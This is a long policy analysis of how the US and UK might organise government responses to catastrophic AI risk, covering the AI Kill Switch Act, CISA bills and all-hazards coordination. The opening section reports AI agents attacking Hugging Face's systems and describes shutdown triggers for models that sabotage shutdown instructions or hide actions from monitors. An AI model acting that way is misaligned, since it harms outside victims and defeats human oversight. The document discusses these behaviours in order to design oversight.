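The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) would create a clearer power to intervene. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it on July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. It would require developers of the largest commercial systems to keep the ability to slow them down or shut them off. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through CISA, could order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence.

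According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, officials could issue orders to a developer if its AI system sabotaged an instruction to shut down, hid its actions from monitors, or caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage without the developer intending it. They might begin by having the company limit access or disable one ability, and they could order a full shutdown if the danger required it. The developer would carry out the order, and the government could then check whether it had complied.

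This proposal comes closest to putting AI emergencies under an all-hazards official, because CISA and FEMA are in the same department. Its secretary could both send generators to hospitals and order the developer to shut off the model. CISA would still need people who can tell whether a shutdown would work and what else would fail if the model stopped.

The bill might not have applied to the attack that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems offered to others. The Hugging Face attack began in an internal test and involved a model that OpenAI hadn't released. Developers would also have 15 days to report an incident, while the attack was over within three. The testing exclusion is understandable, since testers deliberately provoke bad behavior and shouldn't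 have to report it every time they succeed. A better rule would keep the exclusion but still cover any incident that reaches an outsider's computers.

It could also conflict with the FRONTIER Act, which, as introduced, would let only the Secretary of Commerce issue such emergency orders. If Congress passed both bills unchanged, two departments could each claim the authority to decide, or wait for the other to act. Lieu wants his bill passed before this Congress ends, but in late November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee.

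### The 2025 preparedness study

Egan and colleagues wanted the government to settle such questions before an emergency. They proposed a working group on AI and national security, led jointly by the National Security Council and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. They modeled it on the Cyber Response Group, which meets regularly and can set up a team to run the response to a major attack. The working group would prepare playbooks that list the government's legal options for different AI risks and explain how to alert senior officials quickly.

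The federal AI testing center would become the lead agency for AI risks and the government's main source of technical knowledge. The study estimates that 100 staff would cost about $34 million, more than three times the center's current budget. CISA would update its incident response playbooks with help from AI companies and run regular exercises.

CISA held two AI exercises in 2024. The first, in June, included the FBI, the NSA, companies such as OpenAI and Microsoft, and observers from four other countries. The second was in September. Both shaped a January 2025 guide on how companies can voluntarily share information with CISA. Such exercises can teach a company whom to call, but in July 2026 OpenAI didn't know for about a week that it had anything to report. Future exercises could start from that situation, with a victim reporting an attack by an unknown AI agent and officials having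 to find its developer. The national exercise under the 2022 Act, which tests how the government would meet basic needs after a collapse, wouldn't cover this.

Egan and colleagues expected leading AI companies and computing providers to be among the first to detect an incident. In the Hugging Face case, however, the victim detected it before the company whose agents were responsible. Egan and colleagues also asked the White House to prepare mandatory information sharing and testing in case voluntary arrangements proved inadequate, and Congress to protect employees who report dangers. The delays of 2026 are a good reason to put both measures into effect.

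The study's other main proposal was a board to investigate AI incidents afterward. It would improve on the Cyber Safety Review Board, which the Department of Homeland Security set up in 2022. That board's report on a 2023 breach at Microsoft publicly blamed the company for avoidable errors, but the report took almost a year. The board's members were part-time, it couldn't force companies to provide information, and it completed only three major investigations before the Trump administration dismissed its members in early 2025. The proposed board would have full-time members and subpoena power, and would offer legal protection to companies that cooperated.

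### CISA and the House caucus

House Republicans have since proposed a similar board in one of four bills to strengthen CISA's work on AI. Under the ROOT CAUSE Act, CISA would house a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board, which would find the causes of major incidents and recommend ways to prevent more. ExecutiveGov reports that the board would have no power to regulate or enforce rules, and that nobody would face civil or criminal liability based on its findings. A majority of its members would have to vote to open each investigation.

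A board can be useful without enforcement power. The National Transportation Safety Board can't regulate airlines, but airlines and regulators take its findings seriously, and companies may speak more freely to investigators who can't punish them. It can also subpoena evidence. Without that power, an AI board would depend on the company it was investigating to cooperate voluntarily, which was the old cyber board's weakness. With or without subpoena power, a board would investigate only after the emergency, so someone else would have to stop the system.

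The other three bills are more modest. The AI INSIGHT Act would have CISA help civilian agencies track the AI agents on their networks, limit what each agent can reach and shut it off if necessary. That would help if an agency's own agent went wrong, but not if a developer's agent attacked from outside. The BRIDGE AI Act would start a pilot program to bring in AI specialists from laboratories, universities and companies, whom CISA would need if it were to judge shutdown orders. The SECURE IT Act would write into law Homeland Security's existing responsibility for the information technology sector.

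Some House members also want Congress itself to react faster. On November 19, 2026, Representatives George Whitesides, Nathaniel Moran and Don Beyer launched the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Lau and colleagues describe it in their November roundup as a "rapid-response body" that would draw on members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence community. After a serious incident, the caucus would bring together developers, technical experts and officials to brief members and staff and discuss possible policies, according to Whitesides' *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (2026).

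The caucus has 26 founding members besides its three co-chairs. Seven are Republicans, which Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, considers notable given the White House's opposition to regulating AI. Lieu, Obernolte, Trahan and Gottheimer have all joined, so the sponsors of several competing bills would hear the same account of an incident. But a caucus is an informal group without subpoena power, so a developer could decline to attend. It also has no authority over federal agencies, so it couldn't direct CISA or the FBI during an attack.

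## Which arrangement would outlast a change of government

A caucus lasts only as long as its members want it to. An office that watches for AI catastrophe would have to last much longer, because the danger may grow over several presidencies and each new president has different priorities. An all-hazards office might survive changes of president better than one that deals only with AI, but it might also quietly drop its AI work.

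Durability has three parts. The statute or order behind a body stays in force, the body keeps the money and staff to do its work, and the staff still spend their time on the danger the body was supposed to reduce. For example, a 30-person office for catastrophic AI risk could keep its statute, budget and entire staff but fail on the third part because its employees now spend their days helping AI companies win federal contracts.

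### How breadth could help or hurt

Few writers argue in full that either arrangement would last, so both arguments here are reconstructions. Hospitals, power companies and hurricane-prone states would all have a reason to defend a general office, and it would depend less on the politics of AI, which could change after one election. It would also have work in years when no AI system caused trouble, so its staff could keep their skills and contacts.

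But these supporters mostly care about their own hazard. A governor who lobbies for hurricane money has little reason to complain if the office closes its AI desk. Suppose a coordinator has 40 employees, 6 of whom work on AI, and a new director has to cut the staff by 15%. Dropping the AI team would meet the target exactly, and the office would look much the same from outside. If those six people were a separate AI body, cutting them would mean closing that body, and reporters and members of Congress would probably notice.

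The main argument for a dedicated body is that it has a clear constituency and people know whom to blame when an AI agent hacks a company. But a candidate can more easily promise to abolish an AI office than one that also plans for earthquakes.

A general office's breadth helps AI work outlast a change of president only if something protects that work inside the office. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a dedicated AI body has a 60% chance of getting through the change with its work intact. A general office has a 90% chance of surviving, but only a 65% chance of keeping its AI work if it survives. The AI work then survives in 0.9 × 0.65, or about 59% of cases, which is no better than under the dedicated body. If the general office were 80% likely to keep its AI work, the figure would be 72%.

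### The 2023 AI order

An all-hazards coordinator that existed only by executive order could quickly lose its legal basis after a change of government. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI lasted less than 15 months. President Trump rescinded it soon after returning to office in January 2025, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. He didn't need a vote in Congress, and a president can end any executive order the same way.

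The order dealt with one technology but covered many topics, including workers, civil rights, privacy and dangerous capabilities. Each could attract opponents as well as supporters, and the revocation ended the whole order at once. A broad mandate has the same weakness if one unpopular part can bring down the rest.

Some of what the order started has outlived it. The federal AI testing center has kept operating on roughly the same small budget through two name changes and several changes of leader. Eight months after the order was revoked, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal used its threshold of 10^26 operations in their bill. The center probably survived because the new administration could use it to test Chinese models and to give American companies one place in government to call. That protects the center only while each president finds its work useful, and it encourages the center to do whatever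 the current president values.

### The pandemic office

The White House Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy had the legal protection that the AI order lacked, because Congress required it in the bipartisan PREVENT Pandemics Act of 2022. HS Today's *White House Stands Up Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy* (2023) describes the launch of what the Biden administration called a permanent office. The office would coordinate the federal response to outbreaks, oversee vaccine and treatment development, and send Congress a review every two years and a longer-term outlook every five.

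Trump raised the possibility of abolishing the office during his campaign, according to CBS News' *Trump taps Gerald Parker to be new head of pandemic office* (2025). The office later lost all its staff, even though the statute requiring it to exist was not repealed. A Think Global Health article by one of the office's former leaders reports that the Trump administration inherited six staff members and that all had left by the end of June 2025. The same article reports that the office once had more than 20 experts, while NOTUS's *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely* puts its peak at 15 employees in 2024.

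The two accounts also disagree about Gerald Parker, a biosecurity expert. NOTUS and CBS News describe him as Trump's choice to lead the pandemic office. The office's former leader, who was in a good position to know, says in Think Global Health that the appointment never happened and that Parker instead ran the biosecurity team at the National Security Council until he resigned in July 2025.

If that account is right, the government came close to testing the two arrangements side by side. The pandemic office dealt with one kind of hazard, while the National Security Council has coordinated many kinds of security policy since 1947 and had a biosecurity desk. Think Global Health reports that after Parker left, both the office and the desk were empty. The council carried on, so its breadth protected the council but not its biosecurity staff. An all-hazards coordinator could lose its AI team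 in the same way.

Each of the two came back with one appointee. In July 2026 the White House put Sara Brenner, a health official on loan from her department, in charge of the pandemic office, and Rachel Idowu returned to the National Security Council as its director of bioresponse. By then the administration had faced a record measles outbreak, and Ebola was spreading in the Democratic Republic of Congo. The White House told NOTUS that Brenner was there to help with the outbreaks. This gives some support to the idea that visible failures protect a dedicated body, but the pandemic office got only one person after a year of very visible failures. Former officials considered both appointees capable but thought two people were far too few.

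It is harder to judge whether the original purpose survived. The White House says the National Security Council, the Homeland Security Council and the Domestic Policy Council handle pandemic preparedness together. If they do it well, the empty office matters less, but the record on risky pathogen research gives reason to doubt that they do. In 2025 Trump ordered the White House science office to issue new guidelines within 180 days, but the government didn't bar funding for the most dangerous work until July 2026. One former official blamed the delay on constant turnover among the people responsible. The pandemic office's playbook for outbreaks had moved to the National Security Council, where another former official thought staff had taken it out again but didn't know how closely they were following it.

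Even the pandemic office's only appointee, Sara Brenner, may not stay. KFF's tracker *Key Global Health Positions and Officials in the U.S. Government* still listed her as director on November 18. Twelve days later, the health secretary named her acting commissioner of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), according to ABC News' *What to know about acting FDA Commissioner Dr. Sara Brenner* (2026). Running the FDA is a full-time job, so the pandemic office could again have nobody to do its work unless someone else takes over.

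The office's location may be part of the explanation. Many White House staff are political appointees or on loan from other agencies, and tend to leave when the president does. The AI testing center belongs to a department with career civil servants, who usually stay. A coordinator close to the president would have more influence over agencies, but the office would also lose its staff more easily.

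### The 2022 Act and the March 2025 order

The 2022 Act is the closest thing the country has to a general mandate that covers AI, and it is still in the U.S. Code. Hardly anyone has a reason to attack it there, because it sits in the chapter on emergency management, soon after a registry of disaster contractors and a fraud-prevention training program.

One reason may be that the Act requires so little. It has no standing office or staff to cut, and the next assessment isn't due until December 2033. Trump and his successor could each serve a full four-year term without having to send Congress a new assessment. A mandate like this can stay in law for decades while nobody in government thinks about AI catastrophe for years at a time.

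The Act doesn't protect the agencies it relies on either. Its list of officials who must help with the assessment still includes the head of the US Agency for International Development. By February 2025 the Trump administration was closing that agency's missions, as CBS News reported.

General preparedness is also subject to politics. In March 2025 Trump signed an order that gave states and cities a larger role in preparing for disasters. It directed officials to review policies on critical infrastructure and recommend how to move from an all-hazards approach to one based on specific risks. It also called for a national register of risks to infrastructure. The order required only a review and recommendations on the change of approach, and an executive order can't repeal the 2022 Act.

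Still, the order is a reason to doubt that a general office would stay out of politics. Presidents disagree about how much disaster work the federal government should do, and a coordinator identified with the all-hazards approach could lose favor for reasons unrelated to AI. The order could help or hinder efforts to compare risks. A register that ranked dangers would do some of what supporters of a general office want, and it could include AI without being called all-hazards.

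The table compares the bodies and mandates on the three parts of durability.

| Body or mandate | Legal survival | Money and staff | Original purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 AI order | Revoked in January 2025 | Its testing center kept a small budget | Partly continued by the center |
| Federal AI testing center | Survives without a statute of its own | About $10 million a year; no permanent director | Still tests for security risks, with more stress on innovation |
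| Pandemic office | Statute still in force | Empty for about a year, then one official | Three White House councils share the work |
| 2022 Act | Still in force | No office or staff of its own | One study of six hazards; next report due in 2033 |

The testing center has no statute but kept more of its capacity than the pandemic office, which has one. Still, the statute gives Congress grounds to ask why the pandemic office is empty, which nobody would have if the office existed only by order.

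### What voters were worried about

The November 2026 election changed which party controls Congress, but the same president still runs the executive branch. Lau and colleagues give the Democrats at least a 259–173 majority in the House and a 56–44 majority in the Senate. The new majorities can fund an office and question officials who neglect it, but they can't hire its staff.

AI seems to have mattered to voters. In one exit poll cited by Crowell & Moring, 56% of respondents said AI and data centers together were a crucial or major influence on how they voted. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centers. On the face of it, these voters are the constituency that supporters of a dedicated AI body are counting on.

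But the poll combined two subjects, and someone who worries about an electricity bill or a local river may have no opinion on whether a model can help design a pathogen. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports on a separate exit poll, in which data centers were a major factor for over half of voters but not the most important issue. Large majorities, including most Republicans, opposed having one built in their community. Most voters also thought that AI did more harm than good, which is closer to the subject of frontier AI risk, but the harms they had in mind could range from lost jobs to fake images.

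This matters most for the third part of durability. An AI body that depended on these voters for its budget would come under pressure to work on power prices, water use and jobs. Those concerns are reasonable and the work might be useful, but it would leave staff less time for extreme risk. A general office would face less of this pressure because its remit would be catastrophes. A narrow statute could also protect an AI body from it, and the 2024 Senate framework was meant to do this by leaving out bias and jobs. But fewer voters would then care whether the body survived.

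Support in both parties would help either arrangement more than a large majority for one party, because an office that only one party wants is likely to have trouble the next time that party loses. People in both parties oppose data centers, and Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee until January, told the Associated Press that he hopes the parties can agree on catastrophic risk.

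### Who in Congress would be in charge

Congress faces a similar choice between a general office and an AI body. Several Democrats want a select committee, a panel for one subject, to bring the work on AI together. Keith (2026), in *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*, describes a letter that Senator Ben Ray Luján sent to both parties' Senate leaders on September 24. Luján argued that AI "does not fit neatly within a single policy lane" because it involves committees that cover subjects from biotechnology to financial markets. The new panel would "complement, not displace" them. Senator Ruben Gallego had made a similar request two weeks earlier.

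After the election, Senator John Hickenlooper pressed both candidates for Democratic leader to create such a panel. Chris Van Hollen supported a joint House-Senate committee. Ron Wyden, who is about to lead the Finance Committee, wanted to see which topics it would cover, and Bernie Sanders, who expects to chair the health committee, didn't endorse it. Cruz told the Associated Press that taking the issue away from his committee and others "makes no sense", according to WFTV.

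The House has the same problem. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker, declined in October to rule out a panel on AI. By November, some of the Democrats about to lead committees were trying to stop such a panel because it would cut into their jurisdictions, according to a Semafor report described by Lau and colleagues. National Law Review's *Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections* (2026) predicts that House leaders will decide which select committees to create in the rules the new Congress adopts in January. In the Senate, Democrats reelected Chuck Schumer over Van Hollen on December 1, and Schumer hasn't said where he stands on a panel.

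A committee's jurisdiction is the set of subjects on which it can write bills and hold hearings. It gives the chair influence over agencies and attention from the industries those agencies oversee. The chair loses some of both when AI moves to another panel, and so can agree that AI is dangerous and still oppose a panel that would deal with it. Some chairs may also sincerely think their own staff know the subject better. FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’* reports that Representative Zoe Lofgren, who is poised to lead the House Science Committee, already counts AI among her legislative priorities.

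A coordinator for all catastrophes would involve even more congressional committees than an AI body would, because health committees oversee pandemic work, the armed services committees oversee nuclear weapons, and the science committees oversee NASA's search for asteroids. If the coordinator could move money from one danger to another, several chairs would lose influence over their own agencies. They might accept a coordinator who could only give advice, but that coordinator would struggle to settle disputes.

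Congress gave the Department of Homeland Security a broad remit without rearranging its own committees. In 2004 the 9/11 Commission found that the department's leaders answered to 88 committees and subcommittees. Officials who report to that many panels spend much of their time preparing testimony, and no single panel is accountable for the results.

The 2022 Act has a milder form of the same problem. Its reports go to four committees, but not to the House Science Committee, which approved the bill to put the AI testing center into law, or the House Homeland Security Committee, where the AI Kill Switch Act is pending. Members deciding what to do about AI therefore have no guarantee of seeing the one assessment that compares it with other catastrophes.

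Congress could more easily settle which committee oversees an AI body if the body belonged to one department. The testing center, for example, falls naturally under the House Science Committee. A new agency would have no obvious committee at first, and committees might spend months arguing over which should oversee it. Crowell & Moring lists proposals to give AI powers to the Commerce Department, Homeland Security or an independent agency, and each choice would strengthen a different set of committee chairs.

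Select committees tend not to last. Democratic majorities in the House created select committees on climate change in 2007 and 2019. Both ended when Republicans took control, although the standing committees that also dealt with climate remained. A select committee on AI might do good work in 2027 and 2028 and then disappear after the next change of majority.

### What would protect the AI work

These cases don't show that either arrangement lasts longer. There are only a handful, and they differ in much more than breadth. The AI order had no statute behind it, the pandemic office was in the White House and was tied to the politics of COVID-19, and the 2022 Act had no office that could be closed. Nearly all the evidence also comes from one change of president, so it may reflect how this administration treats inherited offices more than how governments usually behave.

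The pandemic office and the biosecurity desk at the National Security Council offer the closest comparison, because they dealt with the same hazard under the same president in the same year. Both lost all their staff. This is weak evidence that an office's breadth makes little difference to the specialists inside it, and it counts somewhat more against the general office, because the case for that office depends on breadth helping them. Supporters of a general office could reply that the council isn't an all-hazards coordinator and that no law required it to keep a biosecurity desk. A statute creating a coordinator could require an AI team with its own budget line, so that a director couldn't cut it without telling Congress.

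Even that would leave funding uncertain. Lofgren accuses the administration of withholding science funds that Congress told agencies to spend, and according to FedScoop she wants spending laws to be "more prescriptive". Congress could specify how much money and how many staff must go to AI work, and when those staff must report. These requirements would help an AI team in either kind of office and make neglect easier to prove, but members of Congress would still have to care enough to object.

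## Ways to divide the work

Congress could divide the work between an AI body and an all-hazards coordinator. The AI body would test models and either make rules for developers or advise whoever makes them. The coordinator would compare AI with other dangers, run exercises and settle disputes between agencies. At least one prominent advocate has supported both kinds of work.

### Advocates on both sides

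In 2022 Brad Carson, a former congressman and Army under secretary, and Mike Rogers, a former chairman of the House intelligence committee, wrote an op-ed supporting the bill that became the 2022 Act. They complained that agencies dealt with pandemics, asteroids and weapons of mass destruction separately, with different priorities and resources. They wanted one assessment of all these risks and a review of plans for keeping the government running after a catastrophe. The op-ed mentions AI only once, in a passage from the National Intelligence Council that lists "runaway AI" alongside engineered pandemics and nuclear war.

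Two years later Carson, by then president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the December 2024 bill for an AI Safety Review Office "a major step forward" on extreme AI risks (MacKenzie, *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks*). This didn't contradict his earlier position, since the 2022 bill was about comparing risks and surviving disasters, while the 2024 bill was about testing models before release. He didn't explain in either place how the two efforts would work together.

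Other advocates concentrate on one side. Global Shield, an international advocacy organization, works on all hazards. Founders Pledge's *Reducing global risks* describes a summit Global Shield held in September 2024, where members of Congress met representatives of FEMA and RAND to discuss how to carry out the 2022 Act. Global Shield also worked with Congress to require a new review of federal continuity plans, which Founders Pledge considers outdated. Founders Pledge gave $550,000 to help launch Global Shield, so its account of the group's influence may be generous.

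The advocacy group ControlAI wants a regulator for AI alone. Its *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes turning the federal AI testing center into an independent agency outside the Commerce Department. Commissioners from both parties would run it on staggered terms, and fees from AI companies could pay for it. Developers would need a license to train a model with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the 2024 bill. The agency could order the shutdown of a dangerous model and would enforce a ban on AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks.

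The two programs suit different expectations about AI. If the main danger is a superintelligent system that nobody can stop, backup offices and food plans won't help much afterwards, so most of the effort should go into prevention. Someone who is unsure which catastrophe will come first gains more from plans that would help after any of them.

Still, the government could adopt both. ControlAI concedes in a footnote that Congress might keep the center in Commerce, move it to another department or create a coordinating body like CFIUS. It advises against putting the center in the Defense Department or an intelligence agency, because legal limits on their dealings with Americans would make it hard to work with US companies. The American AI Security Act, by contrast, would have the NSA, an intelligence agency, review models.

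### What the two offices would exchange

Because a coordinator can't do much with a raw test score, a useful report from the AI body would explain what people could do with the model that they couldn't do before, how sure the testers are, which defenses the model weakens, and how soon other models will be able to do the same. The coordinator would in turn tell the testers what terrorists and hostile governments are trying to do, and arrange for weapons specialists to help the testers.

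The two offices would also have to agree on which results trigger a warning. For example, they might issue one when a model doubles novices' odds of completing a set of harmless laboratory tasks. The AI body would design the test, and biologists would judge whether a doubling matters. The coordinator would get everyone to agree before the results came in, because afterwards they would be arguing about a particular company's product.

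Even when a threshold is clear, it can be hard to tell whether it has been crossed. The 2025 laboratory trial of novices was too small to detect a doubling reliably, so a government that used this threshold would have to pay for much larger trials or rely on a faster, less direct test.

Each year the AI body would tell the coordinator what its work costs and what it can't afford to test. The coordinator would then advise the White House budget office on whether the next few million dollars would do the most good in model testing, DNA screening or vaccines. The coordinator needs the AI body's information because it doesn't know what a good test costs, and the AI body can't give the advice itself because it doesn't know what vaccines can achieve.

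Finally, the coordinator and the AI body both need a way to escalate disagreements. If the coordinator ignores a warning, the head of the AI body should be able to take it to the President. The coordinator should also be able to go to the President if the AI body refuses to delay a model that health officials consider dangerous.

### The United Kingdom

Britain already divides the work roughly this way, though it has no AI regulator. In 2025 the government merged its long-term resilience staff with its crisis response unit to form the COBR Directorate, which prepares for emergencies of all kinds. AISI, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests frontier models.

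*The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026) explains how officials compare risks. Each risk has a lead department, which estimates how likely it is over the next two to five years and how bad a reasonable worst case would be. Expert panels with independent chairs review the estimates. The results go into a classified assessment, and the government publishes a version of it as the National Risk Register. Officials update the assessment on a rolling basis, which suits AI much better than the ten-year cycle in the United States.

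The latest edition of the UK Government's *National Risk Register* came out on July 14, 2026. It adds seven risks, including cyberattacks on data infrastructure, water infrastructure and police systems, according to the Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register*. The announcement links these attacks to the rapid spread of more sophisticated AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* says some of the new cyber scenarios could in theory cause mass casualties. Neither the announcement nor the action plan lists AI as a new risk of its own, so the main change seems to be that AI now appears as something that worsens other risks.

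When asked in February 2026 whether the next register would include loss of control, UK Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis said that the technology department's separate AI risk register covered it and that the 2025 register referred to AI as a chronic risk (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Chronic risks are medium- to long-term problems that gradually weaken the country. The government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) identifies 26 of them, including AI, biodiversity loss and demographic change.

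Classing AI as a slow-moving problem looks out of date. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause 'significant harm' without new rules* reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham read MPs parts of a letter from AISI on November 30, 2026. AISI believed, though with high uncertainty, that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. If AISI is right, AI doesn't belong in that category. Keeping loss of control in one department's register also makes it harder to compare with pandemics, at least in public.

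A minister told the House of Lords in January that AISI shares evidence on the most serious AI risks with the Home Office, the NCSC and other national security organizations, according to Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026). The minister didn't mention the COBR Directorate, though it may be one of those other organizations.

The November letter went straight to Burnham, who then announced a Cabinet committee on AI. He will chair it, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. This route was fast, but it depends on a prime minister who cares about AI, and nobody has to weigh the warning against other dangers.

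The committee was also slow to form. Darren Jones, the minister who presented the 2026 register to Parliament, had called for something similar in 2023 as an opposition MP. Tech Monitor's *AI, cybersecurity and drone attack threats pinpointed in 2023 UK National Risk* (2023) reports that he complained AI was "barely mentioned" in that year's register.

General staff got some practice in November 2026, when a cyberattack hit the Department for Work and Pensions. Burnham said AI tools had enabled the attack. The government took services offline as a precaution, and benefit payments continued. Officials could respond this way without knowing who the attackers were or which model they had used, which supports leaving this part of the response to an AI emergency to general staff.

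Parliamentary critics have focused on the lack of legal power over developers rather than on how AISI and the resilience staff divide the work. In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights found that UK regulators can't test AI systems before release or block dangerous ones (ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*). In October the government said it would look at how to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI policy, objected that the plan put no obligation on AI developers. In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI*, she warned that any reporting duty might apply only to the victims, such as operators of essential services.

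In November another parliamentary committee, covering business and science, proposed dividing the AI work further. According to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, ministers would decide how much risk society should accept, AISI would provide the evidence, and a separate regulator would enforce the limits. The regulator could delay or block a model's release and pause risky training.

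AISI might welcome this division. Gilbert + Tobin's *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election* reports that AISI said in 2024 it wouldn't "hold responsibility for any release decisions". But under this division the testers would have to persuade both the regulator and the coordinator, and each handover takes time.

### One test result, three arrangements

Suppose an American developer plans to release a model in two weeks and has given government testers early access. On Monday, the testers find that the model gives novices substantial help with biological weapons, judging by harmless stand-in tasks. Repeating the test would take another week. Suppose also that Congress has passed a law letting officials delay a release. Without that law, officials would have to improvise, as the administration did with export controls in June 2026, or persuade the developer to wait.

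| | AI inside a general office | A separate AI body | A coordinator working with an AI body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who in government learns first | The office's AI team | The body's testers | The AI body's testers |
| Who can delay the release | The office's director | The head of the body | The head of the AI body |
| Who alerts health agencies | The director | The head of the body, perhaps without any duty to | The coordinator |
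| Likely delay or conflict | The director is busy or wants a second test | Health agencies hear late | The two offices disagree about what to share and how long to wait |

In the general office, one director decides whether to delay the model and whether to warn health officials. If the director understands the finding, they can do both on Monday afternoon. But if a hurricane is approaching, or the director doesn't know enough about AI to trust a single test, both decisions may wait.

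A separate AI body can probably delay the release quickly, because that is a large part of its job. But its staff may keep the result confidential until they finish their review, which could have taken 90 days under the 2024 bill. Keeping it confidential would be a mistake, because stopping one model doesn't remove the danger for long. If freely downloadable models catch up in the four to six months that AISI estimates, a 90-day wait would use up half to three-quarters of the time that health officials and DNA suppliers have to prepare.

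In the divided arrangement, the AI body can delay the release while the coordinator calls the health department, the FBI and NIST's DNA-screening staff. Health officials and the testers may soon argue about how much to share. The officials need enough detail to improve their defenses, while the testers worry that details could leak to attackers and that the developer will share less next time.

A harder disagreement could follow a month later, when the developer has repaired its safeguards and the AI body is ready to allow the release. The coordinator wants to wait until DNA screening improves, since someone may get around the new safeguards. But the AI body has to defend its order in court, and it may have no legal grounds to hold back one company's product because another industry isn't ready. The AI body should make this decision because it has the legal responsibility, but the coordinator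 should be able to appeal to the President.

In Britain, AISI would probably be the first in government to know. IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow If Tech Giants Fail Voluntary Safety* describes the voluntary agreements that give AISI early access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. AISI's remit includes the use of AI to develop biological weapons. It could alert the Home Office the same day, but neither AISI nor the COBR Directorate could order the developer to wait.

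### Objections and what the remedies cost

When two offices share a job, each can assume the other has done it. If hospitals never received the warning, the AI body could say it had told the coordinator, and the coordinator could reply that the testers had sounded unsure.

Congress could reduce this problem by naming a lead agency for each stage. The AI body might lead while the model is still inside the company, and the health department might take over once someone could be using it to make a pathogen. Britain's lead departments serve a similar purpose. This approach would be somewhat less flexible, since an AI system that escaped and attacked several industries might not fit any stage in the law. Agencies that aren't in the lead may also stop paying for their own experts.

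They would have to practice the handovers too, which takes senior officials' time. Britain's largest pandemic exercise had three core days and involved national departments, the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, and local emergency planners. An AI exercise could be much smaller, but it would still need the people who would make decisions in a real emergency.

A deadline would keep the AI body from holding back a result until it was certain. The law could require a preliminary warning within 24 hours and a fuller report after the repeat test. Early warnings would also mean more false alarms. Suppose the AI body tests 40 models a year and 2 are dangerous. A quick test that catches both but wrongly flags a tenth of the other 38 would produce about 6 warnings, only a third of them correct. Health officials might start to ignore the warnings. To reduce that risk, the AI body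 could send preliminary warnings to a few people with security clearances and wait for the second test before alerting hospitals.

Duplicated staff would be a fairly small problem, because the coordinator would need only a few people who can read a model evaluation critically and no testing team of its own. At the staff costs that the 2025 CNAS study estimated for the testing center, six AI specialists would cost about $2 million a year. The two offices would compete for the same scarce people, though, and the AI body might lose some of its best testers to the coordinator.

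Some duplication is also useful because a second group of specialists can catch mistakes. The UK government, for example, set up a dedicated team to challenge its 2026 assessment of how well prepared it was. The coordinator could save money by borrowing specialists from other agencies for a year at a time, but the lending agencies would have to do without them, and each new arrival would have to learn the job.

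The most serious objection is that agencies might ignore a coordinator who has no influence over their budgets. The coordinator could report every year that DNA screening needs more money, and the departments could still request money for other things. The Federation of American Scientists offers, as one option, an AI coordination hub that would combine threat reports and help with exercises. The description doesn't give the hub a role in budgets, so it could have the same problem.

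Congress could give the coordinator a formal part in budget review without letting it control the money. The director of the White House drug policy office already reviews agencies' budget requests for drug control and certifies whether they are adequate. An all-hazards coordinator could do the same for work on catastrophic risks and send its comments to the appropriations committees. A department could still refuse to change its request, but it would have to defend that choice to the committees.

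Having the coordinator review department budgets would add another round to a slow process, and the coordinator would have to hire budget analysts. Departments might also relabel existing projects as work on catastrophic risk to get a good review. The White House budget office would probably resist sharing its influence, and if the president sided with it, the coordinator could be left with little more than the right to comment.
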